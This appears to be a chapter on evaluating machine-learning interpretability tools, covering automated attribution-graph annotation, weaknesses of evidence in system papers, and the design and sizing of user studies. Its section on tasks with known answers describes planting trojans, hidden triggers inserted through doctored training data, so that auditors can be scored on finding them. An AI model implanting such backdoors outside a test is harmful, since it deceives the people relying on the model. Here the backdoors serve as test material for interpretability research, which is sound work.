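
### Automated annotation of attribution graphs

Grouping the nodes of a single attribution graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do it. The model first describes each unit from five passages that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then names groups for the 50 most influential units, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 nodes.

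Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick its member from ten units. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used passages instead of units, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both kinds of group. The first result probably overstates the automatic method's advantage, because the method forms groups from the same kind of machine-written descriptions that the test uses. People also group units by their connections, and such a group can be right even if its members' descriptions differ.

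A stronger test used 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to work out the state (Texas) to reach the answer (Austin). The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed units that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such units. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, so they affect the output.

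Patel and colleagues' method did much worse on about 200 addition problems. When Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups from Patel and colleagues' method had names that described any such mechanism. Most just named tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign. Patel and colleagues studied a different model, Gemma 2 2B, which may not add in quite the same way, but a user reading these labels would learn almost nothing about how it adds. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87% on the test of picking out a member, where chance is 10%. A group can therefore be coherent, which is what this test measures, and still be useless for explaining the behaviour.

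In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) run each unit on a handful of related prompts and use fixed rules to group units by the words they respond to or promote. For the Dallas question, they put 458 of 1,182 units into eight groups. These groups carry 53% of the influence that flows from the input to the output, compared with 30% for a human-made version with 21 units. Eight groups are much easier to read than 1,182 units, but nearly half of the influence doesn't pass through them.

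To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one US state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model output the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random units from the same layers. They counted the best of several combinations and strengths for each pair, which raises the success rate, but they gave the random units a similar advantage. The success rate was only 18.9% for questions about painters' first names, so an evaluator should repeat the test on the user's own kind of task.

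People can also use automation to choose which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten by hand. Two were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and units for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. At the prices above, automated annotation would cost roughly $50, while annotating all 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

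Nobody knows how many interesting graphs were among the other 990. An evaluator could estimate this by reading a random sample of the rejected ones. If a sample of 50 contained nothing of interest, the share $p$ of interesting graphs among the rejected could still be as high as the solution of

$$(1 - p)^{50} = 0.05,$$

which is about 6%, or 58 graphs, at 95% confidence. The reader would also have to work from the original nodes, because poor labels may be the reason the judge passed over a graph. At one to two hours each, checking those 50 would take 50 to 100 hours.

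## Judging the evidence that system papers report

An evaluator would need months to run all these tests on every candidate system. The developers have usually published their own evaluation, which takes an hour or two to read critically. The reader's main job is to check whether the evidence supports the claim that matters to the user, because it often supports only a weaker one.

### Five forms of evidence

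Most of these papers draw on five forms of evidence, which a tool for correcting wrong labels can illustrate. *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model that sorts photographs from online clothes shops into 14 types and gets only 61% right. A scatterplot shows each photograph as a dot, coloured by its labelled type. An expert can spot a red dot in a purple group, look at the photograph and correct its label.

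The easiest evidence to produce is a usage scenario, which the developers write themselves. For example, an imaginary analyst notices a red dot, opens its photograph and finds a sweater labelled as a shirt. The scenario explains how the tool is meant to work, but developers can write it without anyone outside the team having used the tool. *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a review of visualisation research in the humanities, scored papers on the quality of their evaluations. Papers built around the author's own walkthrough had the lowest average score, and those built around interviews had the next lowest.

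In an expert case study, an expert uses the tool while the developers watch or help. This can show that someone with the right background can operate the tool and reach a conclusion they find interesting, but not that the tool led them to it, because nobody knows what the same expert would have found without it.

Questionnaires and interviews record what users think. They are good for finding a confusing chart or a missing function, but the questions need checking. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies simply asked people whether something was explainable, or asked them to choose between the new method and an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

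Timed tasks measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions with known answers. If similar people do the same tasks with another tool, the difference in results can show the tool's effect. But the tasks are often much smaller than the work the tool is meant to support. The developers of ATMSeer, a display for controlling software that chooses and tunes models automatically, gave 13 people eight small tasks that involved finding information on the screen. Success at these tasks is evidence that people can read the display, which is how the developers used it, but it is little evidence about whether they would choose a better model.

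An algorithm benchmark involves no users. For the clothing tool, it might measure how long the scatterplot takes to draw, or how well it keeps similar photographs together. It can settle a claim about the software's speed or accuracy, but in Munzner's nested model it is evidence about only the innermost level.

A paper can include all five and still leave its main claim untested. In *Striking the Right Balance* (2024), Lin, Wang and colleagues found that 35% of 214 visualisation papers combined quantitative results, qualitative results and case studies. They argue that the number and type of evaluations should depend on what a paper claims, and that adding more does not in itself improve the paper.

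### How often papers use each form

Fewer than 7% of 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021 used experiments, while about 48% used case studies and 32% used interviews, according to Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*. Zhang thinks the main reason is that how people work with these systems is hard to control. For example, one user may compare several AI models by going through them one at a time, while another may compare one property at a time across all of them. Such differences in strategy can hide the effect of the tool, but requiring everyone to use the same strategy might make some people fail because it is unfamiliar. Zhang suggests testing a system's core parts separately as a compromise, but those tests don't show how often users complete the whole task.

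For *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2021) coded 71 evaluations that involved people, from 67 papers published between 2012 and 2020. About 90% of the papers (86% in another passage of the survey) reported qualitative results, such as comments from interviews, and 37% reported quantitative ones. The quantitative results include ratings of things like trust, so probably fewer than 37% of the papers measured how well people worked.

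The number of participants ranged from 1 to 199. The mean was 16, but the median was only six. Six people can tell a developer a lot about what is confusing, but they can't establish a success rate. If all six complete a task, the true success rate $p$ could still be as low as the solution of

$$p^6 = 0.05,$$

which is about 61%, at 95% confidence. Even this assumes that the six are a random sample of the intended users, which they seldom are.

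The studies were also short. Where papers gave a duration, the median was 56 minutes, and only two studies followed users over a long period. In 13% of the evaluations, a visualisation specialist worked alongside the participant and gave technical help. This is a sensible way to learn what an expert wants to know, but it can't show that the expert could use the system alone. Another 35% of evaluations gave no information about training.

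Sperrle and colleagues found that developers often didn't evaluate the properties that had motivated their systems. Many papers named trust as a reason for building the system, but only seven studies (10%) measured whether users trusted the model. One team worked with a bank on a display for finding fraud and described trust as one of the main concerns of financial institutions. They instead evaluated the display by comparing it with other software and counting certain patterns of interaction as "insights".

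None of the studies measured the fidelity of an explanation. The review covers only evaluations with people, so some of these papers may have tested fidelity separately. The review also makes the field look better than it is, because it most often excluded papers for offering only the authors' own scenarios, or case studies that ignored human factors.

Hariharan Subramonyam and Jessica Hullman spent two to three hours reading each of the 52 papers they reviewed for *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*. They began with 414 papers from 2010 to 2022 and kept the 76 that had an interactive display, explicit design goals, some evaluation, and a clear account of how the tool could help people change a model. They then sampled 52 of those.

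| What the paper contains | Papers | Share of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Case-style account of an analysis with the tool | 52 | 100% |
| Users' opinions | 34 | 65.4% |
| Measured performance of an algorithm | 10 | 19.2% |
| Measured performance of users | 8 | 15.4% |
| An action that followed from an insight, real or proposed | 42 | 80.8% |
| An action that someone carried out | 27 | 51.9% |
| An action that an expert carried out | 15 | 28.8% |
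| A described or measured effect of the action on the model or its pipeline | 19 | 36.5% |

These percentages are calculated from the counts because a few of the percentages printed in the review, such as 82.7% for the 42 papers, don't match them. The case-style accounts include both real experts and imaginary users. Someone acted on an insight in 27 papers, but in 12 of those only the authors did, as part of their own examples.

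The last row matters most. All 52 papers explained how their tool could help people change a model, but 33 (63.5%) gave no concrete evidence of an effect. Some had a good reason. For example, one tool was meant for teaching beginners, who don't need to improve a model. The exact counts depend on individual judgement, because Subramonyam and Hullman divided the papers between them after coding five together, but reclassifying a few borderline papers would not change the overall result.

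The two reviews cover papers published up to 2020 and 2022, and newer counts only partly update them. Lin and colleagues examined 214 papers from the 2023 and 2024 conference issues of a leading visualisation journal, and found that 63.6% had a quantitative evaluation and 73.4% a qualitative one. These figures don't necessarily show progress, because Lin and colleagues include all kinds of information visualisation and count questionnaire scores and algorithm metrics as quantitative. Zhang reports that preliminary results for papers after 2021 resemble the earlier ones. Xing and colleagues' survey extends to 2025, but it doesn't record whether the changes it counts helped.

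*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) covers a neighbouring area, systems that let people work with charts through a language model. Of 25 papers with a user evaluation, 19 used rating scales, 10 measured accuracy or performance and seven measured completion time. So measurement may be more common in some newer work, but no recent review seems to have repeated Subramonyam and Hullman's close reading.

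Suh and colleagues found a far lower share for explainable AI as a whole. Of 18,254 papers, they identified only 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation with people. This is probably an underestimate, because they looked for human studies only among the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and would have missed any study mentioned only in the main text. They point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

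### One success and the average benefit

Most of the 52 papers support their tool with one to three examples in which it seems to help. Subramonyam and Hullman call this an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can help at least once. Showing that the tool helps on average requires many more cases and a baseline for what the experts would have done without it.

Let $T_i$ be the result of working on problem $i$ with the tool and $B_i$ the result with the baseline. An existence proof needs a single problem where $T_i > B_i$. A claim about the average says that

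$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(T_i - B_i) > 0$$

over $n$ problems that represent the user's work. Even this differs from the claim that a tool usually helps. A tool that saves an hour on nine problems and wastes 20 hours on the tenth usually helps, but it costs its user 11 hours over the ten.

Most case studies report only $T_i$. In one of the reviewed papers, an expert used a visual tool to examine an image classifier, added batch normalisation (a step that rescales the activity between layers) and retrained the model, which lowered its error by 9%. This is better evidence than most of the papers offer, because the expert changed the model and the paper reports the measured effect. But batch normalisation is a standard technique, and the expert might have tried it anyway. Without an estimate of $B_i$, the case shows only that an expert improved a model while using the tool.

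A single case can be convincing if there is some indication of what would have happened without the tool. The bug that the What-If Tool revealed was in a model already in use, so the team's ordinary checks had presumably missed it. The tool therefore probably helped in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often it would help other teams.

It can also be hard to tell whether the display caused a measured improvement. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, call this the attribution problem. If a model improves after an expert works with an interactive system, the cause could be a better learning algorithm, the expert's knowledge or repeated tuning. Someone who wants to reuse only the display needs to know which, though someone deciding whether to adopt the whole system may not. Testing the parts separately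 can help, but it isn't always possible, because insights often come from the interaction between the person and the model.

The measure of improvement also needs checking. Most of the 19 papers that reported an effect gave a change in accuracy or error, but greater accuracy is not always what the user wants. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe agronomists who deliberately accepted less accurate models to get simpler ones they could interpret. They also cite research in which people made worse decisions after a model was updated to be more accurate, because it no longer behaved as they expected.

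### Experts, datasets and chosen examples

A system may also succeed in a paper because the conditions were unusually favourable. Developers often consult a few experts while designing a system and then ask the same people to evaluate it. In one of the 52 papers, the developers met regularly with six deep learning experts over twelve months, and three of them co-authored the paper. These experts helped decide what the system should do, so it is likely to suit them. They have also had months to learn it, and some have a stake in its success.

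Working this way makes sense because experts are scarce and a long collaboration can reveal needs that a one-hour interview would miss. But helping to design an explanation doesn't guarantee that someone understands it. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be greatly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to create. An evaluator should give more weight to outside experts who are seeing the system for the first time, even if there are only two or three, and should check whether the paper says how the developers recruited them.

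Evaluation results also depend on what the participants know. The imagined user in one paper was a domain expert unfamiliar with complex modelling, but the tool required this person to interpret residuals (the gaps between predictions and true values) and parameter weights. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that evaluations should consider how well users understand the model behind a display. Someone may read a scatterplot easily but draw the wrong conclusion because they don't know how an algorithm produced its axes. If all the participants were machine learning researchers, a good result is weak evidence that the tool would work for doctors or loan officers.

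Familiar datasets create another problem. Nine of the 52 papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Researchers have studied these datasets for years, and developers often validate a new tool by showing that it reveals a pattern others have already found. This is a reasonable first check because a display that hides a known pattern is probably faulty. But the developers know what they are looking for and can adjust the tool until the pattern appears, which a user with unfamiliar data can't do. The team with the six experts, for example, reported that MNIST was too simple to teach them much about diagnosing and refining a model.

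Readers also seldom learn how many examples the developers tried before they found the ones in the paper. Suppose a tool reveals something useful on only 5% of problems, and its developers try 40. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%,$$

and the chance of at least two is about 60%. The paper could then present two impressive discoveries, just as it could if the tool worked half the time. The developers need not be dishonest, since any author would choose clear examples. But the reader can't tell the two tools apart without knowing about the other 38 attempts. Subramonyam and Hullman found one paper that described exploring a large number of possible analyses before choosing its examples. Even there, it was unclear whether finding successful examples had required the search.

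### When a design study needs no average effect

Researchers who do design studies can reasonably reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. Sedlmair and colleagues define a design study as a project in which researchers analyse a real problem that domain experts face, build a visual system to help solve it, validate the design and draw lessons for later designers. Readers can judge such a study without an estimate of the system's average effect, by asking whether the problem is real, whether the design choices follow from it and whether the lessons would help someone with a similar problem. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that many of the papers they read resemble design studies, and that it may be too early to expect general results from them.

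The reply works when the paper makes only that kind of claim. Suppose a team reports that five hospital researchers could not use their old software to compare two groups of patients, explains why a particular layout solves this, and describes where it still fails. A reader with a similar problem learns something useful, even from five people. Meyer and Dykes, who write about rigour in design research, also say its claims should be explicit and appropriately scoped.

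The reply fails when the paper concludes that its tool improves models, or that human knowledge does so in general. It also fails when later papers treat a collection of design studies as proof. One of the 52 papers cites earlier systems as evidence that interpreting deep networks with visual analytics "has achieved great success". If the evidence for each of those systems is a few chosen cases, citing more systems does not establish an average benefit.

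Developers sometimes add that a comparison would be unfair because no similar system exists. ATMSeer's developers gave this reason for leaving out a baseline, since any system they could find would have been drastically inferior. That is a good reason not to claim victory over a weak rival, but users always have some way of working already. Other teams have found a usable comparison:

- One study of scientists' trust compared a new analysis tool with conventional software of their choice, such as R or Excel. Trust was no different on simple retrieval tasks, but it was higher with the new tool on two of four complex ones.
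- The developers of Silva, a system for finding unfairness in data and models, compared it with an existing industry product, and participants made more correct discoveries with Silva.
- Three related papers on topic models, which group documents by subject, had no correct answer to compare against. Their authors asked independent people to rate the original and refined models without knowing which was which.

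Sperrle and colleagues discuss all of these and also suggest splitting the evaluation of a complex system across several papers. This seems better than expecting one paper to both introduce a system and prove its general value. The first paper can make the case for the design, as long as nobody cites it as if the later tests had already been done.

### Seven questions to ask of any paper

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that authors report seven things. They call their recommendations tentative and have not tested whether following them leads to better research. Readers can still use the items as questions about a paper, and developers can often answer by email any that are not covered in the paper.

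1. **Which datasets did the developers use, in the examples as well as the evaluation?** At least one should resemble the user's own data. If all of them are standard collections, the user's first trial will also be the first realistic test.
2. **What limits of size and memory does the system have?** Some systems in the review could handle only 20 classes, and others 100 or 1,000.
3. **How long does it take to learn?** The paper should give both the time its participants needed and the time a new user should expect. An expert who spent a year helping to design the system is a poor guide to the second.
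4. **What confused people, and where did they fail?** DECODE's developers reported that one expert rejected good descriptions after reading a suggested phrase too early. Details like this help a new user avoid the same mistake. If a paper reports only successes, its authors may not have looked for failures.
5. **How did the model perform before and after the changes that the tool inspired?** The figures should come from data that played no part in finding the problem, because a change can fit the examples on the screen and fail on new ones. If the model is in use, the paper should also report what happened there.
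6. **Which settings did the developers use to prepare the data and the display, and how did they choose them?** For a t-SNE map, these include the perplexity. If the developers tried many values and kept the clearest picture, a user with new data may not get one like it.
7. **How much time and effort did it take to find the examples in the paper?** Two discoveries from two attempts are much stronger evidence than two from 40. The answer also gives users some idea of how long they might have to search before they find anything.

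## Designing a user study that can tell two systems apart

When the published evidence doesn't show which system to use, an evaluator can run a new study. Its value depends mostly on decisions made before the first session, because the evaluator can't add a missing baseline during analysis.

The first step in designing the study is to state a claim it can test. Suppose a team wants to know whether a browser for SAE features helps people audit language models. A testable claim would be that, given an hour, machine learning engineers identify a hidden habit in a model more often with the browser than by chatting with the model. If the claim is vague, the study may find that people answer faster with the browser but get fewer answers right, and nobody will have agreed beforehand whether that counts as success. The team also has to decide how large a gain would be worth having. Naqvi, Divvi and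 colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They advise against taking this figure from a small pilot study, which is better for estimating how much results vary and how many people drop out.

### Participants and the baseline

If experts will use the system, they are the obvious participants, but few have time. Students and online crowdworkers are easier to recruit, and their results can be informative if the task doesn't require knowledge they lack. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) could test interpretability tools on crowdworkers because the participants had to recognise ordinary things, such as a smiley face. Participants who lack the background tend to fail at reading the display,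 before they can reason about the model. A few questions about the display before the main task will show whether they can read it.

The baseline group should use whatever people would otherwise use, with the same time and information as the group using the new tool. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes a study of ReGroup, which suggests people to add to a group on a social network. Its developers had 12 participants build groups with ReGroup and by the usual method of searching by name or scrolling through an alphabetical list. Including this baseline let the developers see when their tool was worth using. The usual method worked well for small groups, and ReGroup worked best for larger, more varied ones.

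A weak baseline can make almost any tool look good. In health education, Naqvi and colleagues report typical gains of 0.7–1.0 standard deviations when researchers compare teaching with no teaching, but often only 0.1–0.3 when they compare two teaching methods. The figures for interpretability tools may differ, but the pattern is probably similar. If the baseline group scores no better than guessing, or gives up early, that suggests the baseline was too weak.

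### Tasks with known answers

To score users' answers, the evaluator has to know the right answer, which is seldom known for real models. A common solution is to plant a fault. Casper and colleagues used 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Researchers usually implant trojans by adding doctored examples to the training data. The triggers were small patches, image styles and natural objects. A smiley-face patch made the network classify images as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). In one part of the original study, crowdworkers picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

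Multiple choice is easy to score, but it gives participants a list of possible answers, which a real auditor doesn't have. Free answers are more realistic, though scoring them requires a written marking scheme and markers who don't know which tool each person used.

Planted faults also differ from natural ones. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* describes tests with trojans as a basic sanity check, because many real faults may not resemble them. An evaluator can reduce this problem by planting several kinds of fault. Some models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a participant who always reports one will look like a good auditor.

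If nearly everyone succeeds with both tools, or nearly everyone fails, the study can't distinguish the tools. A pilot with a handful of people is usually enough to find tasks of medium difficulty.

### Training and assignment

A study with short training measures how quickly people can learn a tool, which is right for a tool people will use once but unfair to one a team would use every day. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, gave biologists a 15-minute tutorial on one of five tools for studying gene activity. Two of the six people assigned to GeneSpring spent 45 minutes trying to learn it and then gave up on the analysis. Another tool, the Hierarchical Clustering Explorer (HCE), rearranged the columns of the data by similarity, which made changes across the experimental conditions harder to see. Users could turn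 this off, but the tutorial didn't cover it, and none of the four people who most needed the option asked about it.

Signs of too little training include scores that keep rising from one task to the next and usage logs in which people never open a function they needed. A practice task with a pass mark helps, but it should be short. In a pilot study by Saraiya and colleagues, people spent so long on practice data that they were tired before they reached the real data.

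The evaluator should assign people to tools at random. If people choose for themselves, those who pick the new tool may be more skilled or more enthusiastic, and the study will credit the tool with the difference. But simple random assignment often produces unequal groups when the study is small. Suppose four of 12 participants are experts and the evaluator splits the 12 into two groups of six. The chance that one group gets at least three of the four experts is

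$$1 - \frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{12}{6}} = 1 - \frac{420}{924} \approx 55\%.$$

Assigning two experts to each tool before assigning the other participants keeps one group from having more experts than the other. A short test before the study, with everyone using the same familiar tool, shows whether the groups are equally able.

### Measures and a fixed analysis

Task success is usually the best main measure. Time is hard to interpret without it, since people who give up also finish quickly. Questionnaires can help explain a result, but people's opinions of a tool may not reflect how well they worked with it.

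Recording many measures is fine as long as the evaluator chooses the main one in advance. Suppose a tool makes no difference to any of five unrelated measures. If the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Before the first session, the evaluator should write down the main measure, the statistical test, the rules for excluding participants and how the analysis will handle dropouts. Publishing this plan with a date, known as preregistration, lets readers compare it with the final paper. Without a published plan, readers can only look for hints that the analysis changed after the data came in, such as a headline result on a measure missing from the introduction. The evaluator can still explore the data afterwards, provided the paper labels those findings as exploratory.

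### How many people the study needs

Suppose half of auditors succeed with the baseline, and a rise to 70% would justify adopting the new tool. By convention, a study should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

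$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The first $z$ value is 1.96 for the 5% level, and the second is 0.842 for 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 70%, this gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.48} + 0.842\sqrt{0.46}\right)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 93,$$

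or about 186 people in total. If the evaluator expects 10% to drop out, the study should start with 104 per group. Testing five main measures at the 1% level each, to avoid the false alarms described above, would raise the number from 93 to about 139.

The required number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Success with the baseline | Success with the tool | People per group |
|---|---|---|
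| 50% | 60% | 387 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 80% | 38 |
| 50% | 90% | 19 |

Studies of visual systems for machine learning are rarely this large. The median in the review by Sperrle and colleagues was six participants. Even a study twice that size, with six people per tool, would hardly ever detect a rise in success rate from 50% to 70%. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, the result is significant only if all six succeed with one tool and at most one with the other, or if five succeed with one and none with the other. With true rates of 50% and 70%, this happens about 2% of the time. When it does, the observed difference is at least 83 percentage points, about four times the real one. Naqvi and colleagues warn that small studies usually miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the significant effects they do find.

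A small study that finds no significant difference is very weak evidence that two tools are equally good. When an evaluator can't recruit enough people, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power that the available sample would give, pooling participants with other centres, or limiting the study to a more uniform group. They add that later researchers can combine small studies if the reports are transparent and the designs avoid bias. AI agents are easier to get in large numbers, but they are suitable test users only if agents will use the tool.

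### Using each person more than once

A study also needs fewer people if everyone uses both tools, because differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes two groups of 63 people, but only 34 people in total if each person provides both measurements. These numbers refer to the same difference between tools only when a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With a weaker correlation, the saving is smaller.

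If 50% of people succeed with the baseline and 70% with the tool, the usual sample-size formula for paired results gives about 96 people in total when success with one is unrelated to success with the other. If everyone who succeeds with the baseline also succeeds with the tool, 37 people are enough.

When each person uses both tools, the first session can change the second. Nobody can discover the same planted fault twice, so each person needs a different fault for each tool, and every fault should appear equally often with both. Half the participants should start with each tool. This balancing doesn't remove every effect of order. Suppose people succeed 70% of the time with the browser, whether they use it first or second, and 50% of the time by chatting if they chat first. People who have already used the browser know what hidden habits look like, so their success rate by chatting is 65%.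 The average for chatting is then 57.5%, and the browser's measured advantage falls from 20 points to 12.5. Liu and Heer's experiment on delays showed a lasting effect of this kind. An evaluator can check for such an effect by comparing only first sessions, though this gives up the advantage of the paired design.

Giving each person several tasks with one tool also helps, but less than the number of tasks suggests. People who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next, so four attempts by one person contain less information than one attempt by each of four people. Naqvi and colleagues give a correction for grouped observations, such as students in the same class, which also applies to tasks done by the same person. It multiplies the required number of observations by

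$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results. With four tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the study needs about 177 attempts per group, or 44 people instead of 93. With eight tasks it needs 36. However many tasks each person does, the number can't fall below about 28.

An evaluator who treats all those attempts as independent will get error margins that are too narrow. The tasks are also a sample. If everyone works on the same four planted faults, having many participants makes the result precise for those four but provides little evidence about other faults.

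### Counting discoveries nobody asked for

Tasks with known answers leave out discoveries that the evaluator didn't anticipate. Saraiya and colleagues developed insight-based evaluation to measure these. They gave participants data and a tool but no tasks, then counted and scored each person's insights, defining an insight as a single observation about the data.

The thirty volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field. Each worked with one of five tools and one of three datasets, so there were six people per tool but only two per combination. Assignment was random, except that nobody got a tool they had used before. After the tutorial, participants listed the questions they would normally ask about such data. They then explored the data while thinking aloud, until they felt they would learn nothing more.

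The researchers later watched the videos and recorded when each insight came, whether it answered one of the participant's own questions, and whether it led to a new hypothesis. A biologist scored each insight's value from 1 to 5. A trivial remark, such as that one gene was high in one experiment, scored 1 or 2, and an insight that created, confirmed or contradicted a hypothesis scored 4 or 5. The biologist and a visualisation expert also judged whether each insight was correct.

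The participants had listed 31 different questions, and Saraiya and colleagues also counted how many of these each tool could potentially answer, given suitable data. That count is close to a feature checklist, but it gave a different order from the sessions:

| Tool | Questions it could answer, of 31 | Results of the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GeneSpring | 31 | Slowest to a first insight; significantly lower total value than Spotfire |
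| Spotfire | 27 | Most insights and highest total value |
| HCE | 15 | Fewest insights overall, but the best results on the virus data; the only tool with incorrect insights |
| TimeSearcher | 14 | About level with Spotfire on data recorded over time, much weaker on the rest |
| Clusterview | 11 | Fastest to a first insight; level with Spotfire on the lupus data |

GeneSpring had the most functions and could answer every question, but most of its users were too busy learning it to get past simple insights. Clusterview could answer only about a third of the questions but matched Spotfire on one dataset. The best tool also depended on the data, so a study that used only the virus data would have favoured HCE.

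With only 30 participants, these results are suggestive at best. Five tools form ten pairs, and the study compared every pair on several measures and three datasets, so some significant differences could be due to chance. Saraiya and colleagues treat the results mainly as general tendencies. The participants were also new to the tools, had no stake in the data and mostly worked for less than two hours. People with more biological experience found no more than the others. The tools may have made poor use of expertise, as the researchers conclude, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of experience.

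When the scores are added up, five trivial remarks worth one point each count as much as one new hypothesis, so a tool that encourages people to make many trivial remarks can score well. Reporting correct insights, errors and hypotheses separately is safer. The method also takes a lot of work and needs an expert who knows the data and isn't a participant.

An evaluator can often test a claim about a model the same day, whereas a new idea about a gene in biology may need months of laboratory work. A user study of interpretability tools can therefore score a claim on whether it is true as well as on how interesting an expert finds it.

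### Finding out which function made the difference

A comparison of whole systems can show which one people do better with, but not why. GeneSpring and Spotfire differed in their menus, views, ways of selecting data and much else. Saraiya and colleagues suspect that GeneSpring's users did worse partly because simple tasks took too many clicks. This explanation is plausible and based on watching and listening to the users, but any of the other differences could also be a cause.

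An evaluator can isolate a cause by comparing a system with a copy that lacks one function. With HCE, one group could have used the normal version, which rearranges the columns, and another a version that kept them in their original order. If the second group had done better on the lupus data, the rearranging would have been the cause, because nothing else differed. That result would also have shown that removing a function can improve a tool.

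Two studies in the review by Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton compared a system with a stripped-down version of itself. One asked 300 online participants to answer questions about census data, with and without the system's suggestions. People did significantly better with the suggestions on every task, and the design supports attributing the improvement to them. The other study compared a photo editor with a version without visual feedback, an optimising slider or the ordering of search results by similarity. Participants preferred the full version, but the comparison can't show which of the three features they valued.

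Removing functions one at a time has its own trap, because functions can depend on each other or replace each other. Here are two invented cases:

| Version of the tool | Success if A and B only work together | Success if A and B do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither function | 50% | 50% |
| Only A | 50% | 70% |
| Only B | 50% | 70% |
| Both functions | 70% | 70% |

In the first case, removing either function lowers performance by 20 points, so adding the two losses overstates the total benefit as 40 points when it is actually 20. In the second, removing either function doesn't change performance, and a developer might wrongly conclude that both are useless. Testing all four versions avoids these mistakes but requires 372 people, at 93 per version. Most evaluators will have to choose one or two functions they have specific reason to doubt.

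When a system combines a display with an algorithm that learns from the user, Boukhelifa and colleagues suggest comparing the user alone, the algorithm alone, and the two working together. They also ask developers to build systems whose parts are easier to separate.

### Long-term field studies

Laboratory studies also can't show whether people will keep using a tool. In *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006), Shneiderman and Plaisant propose following three to five experts for several weeks or months while they use a tool on their own problems. First, the researchers record how each expert works now and agree with them on what would count as professional success, such as submitting a scientific paper. They train the experts properly, log which functions they use, visit regularly, and give them a notebook for recording problems and discoveries.

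Shneiderman and Plaisant also tell researchers to encourage people to use whichever tool is best for each job. Otherwise, participants may use the new one to please the researcher. If people are free to choose, their return to the tool is evidence that they find it worthwhile, and a participant who drops out may have learned something about the tool that the evaluator should ask about. The format can even accommodate confidential data, because analysts can describe the benefits in general terms, as HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation* explains. (HCIL is Shneiderman and Plaisant's laboratory at the University of Maryland.)

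In one such study, five experts worked with HCE, the tool that had produced the fewest insights in the laboratory comparison. The researchers met them for about an hour a week for up to six weeks. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made what Shneiderman and Plaisant call important discoveries, including a strong link between a gene and body composition.

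This suggests that poor results from beginners in one session may not predict what trained people can do with a tool over several weeks. It doesn't show that HCE is better than Spotfire, because the study had no comparison group and concentrated on a ranking function that wasn't available in the laboratory comparison. Shneiderman also helped to develop HCE, and the researchers improved it at the participants' request.

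Even with months of records, it is difficult to tell whether a tool led to a discovery. Shneiderman and Plaisant admit that new results from colleagues or a change of management can also explain why a project succeeds. They suggest having participants start at different times so that researchers can fix problems with the training before the later ones begin. If the evaluator also randomizes the starting order, the people still waiting can serve as a baseline, although three to five people are far too few to estimate an average gain.

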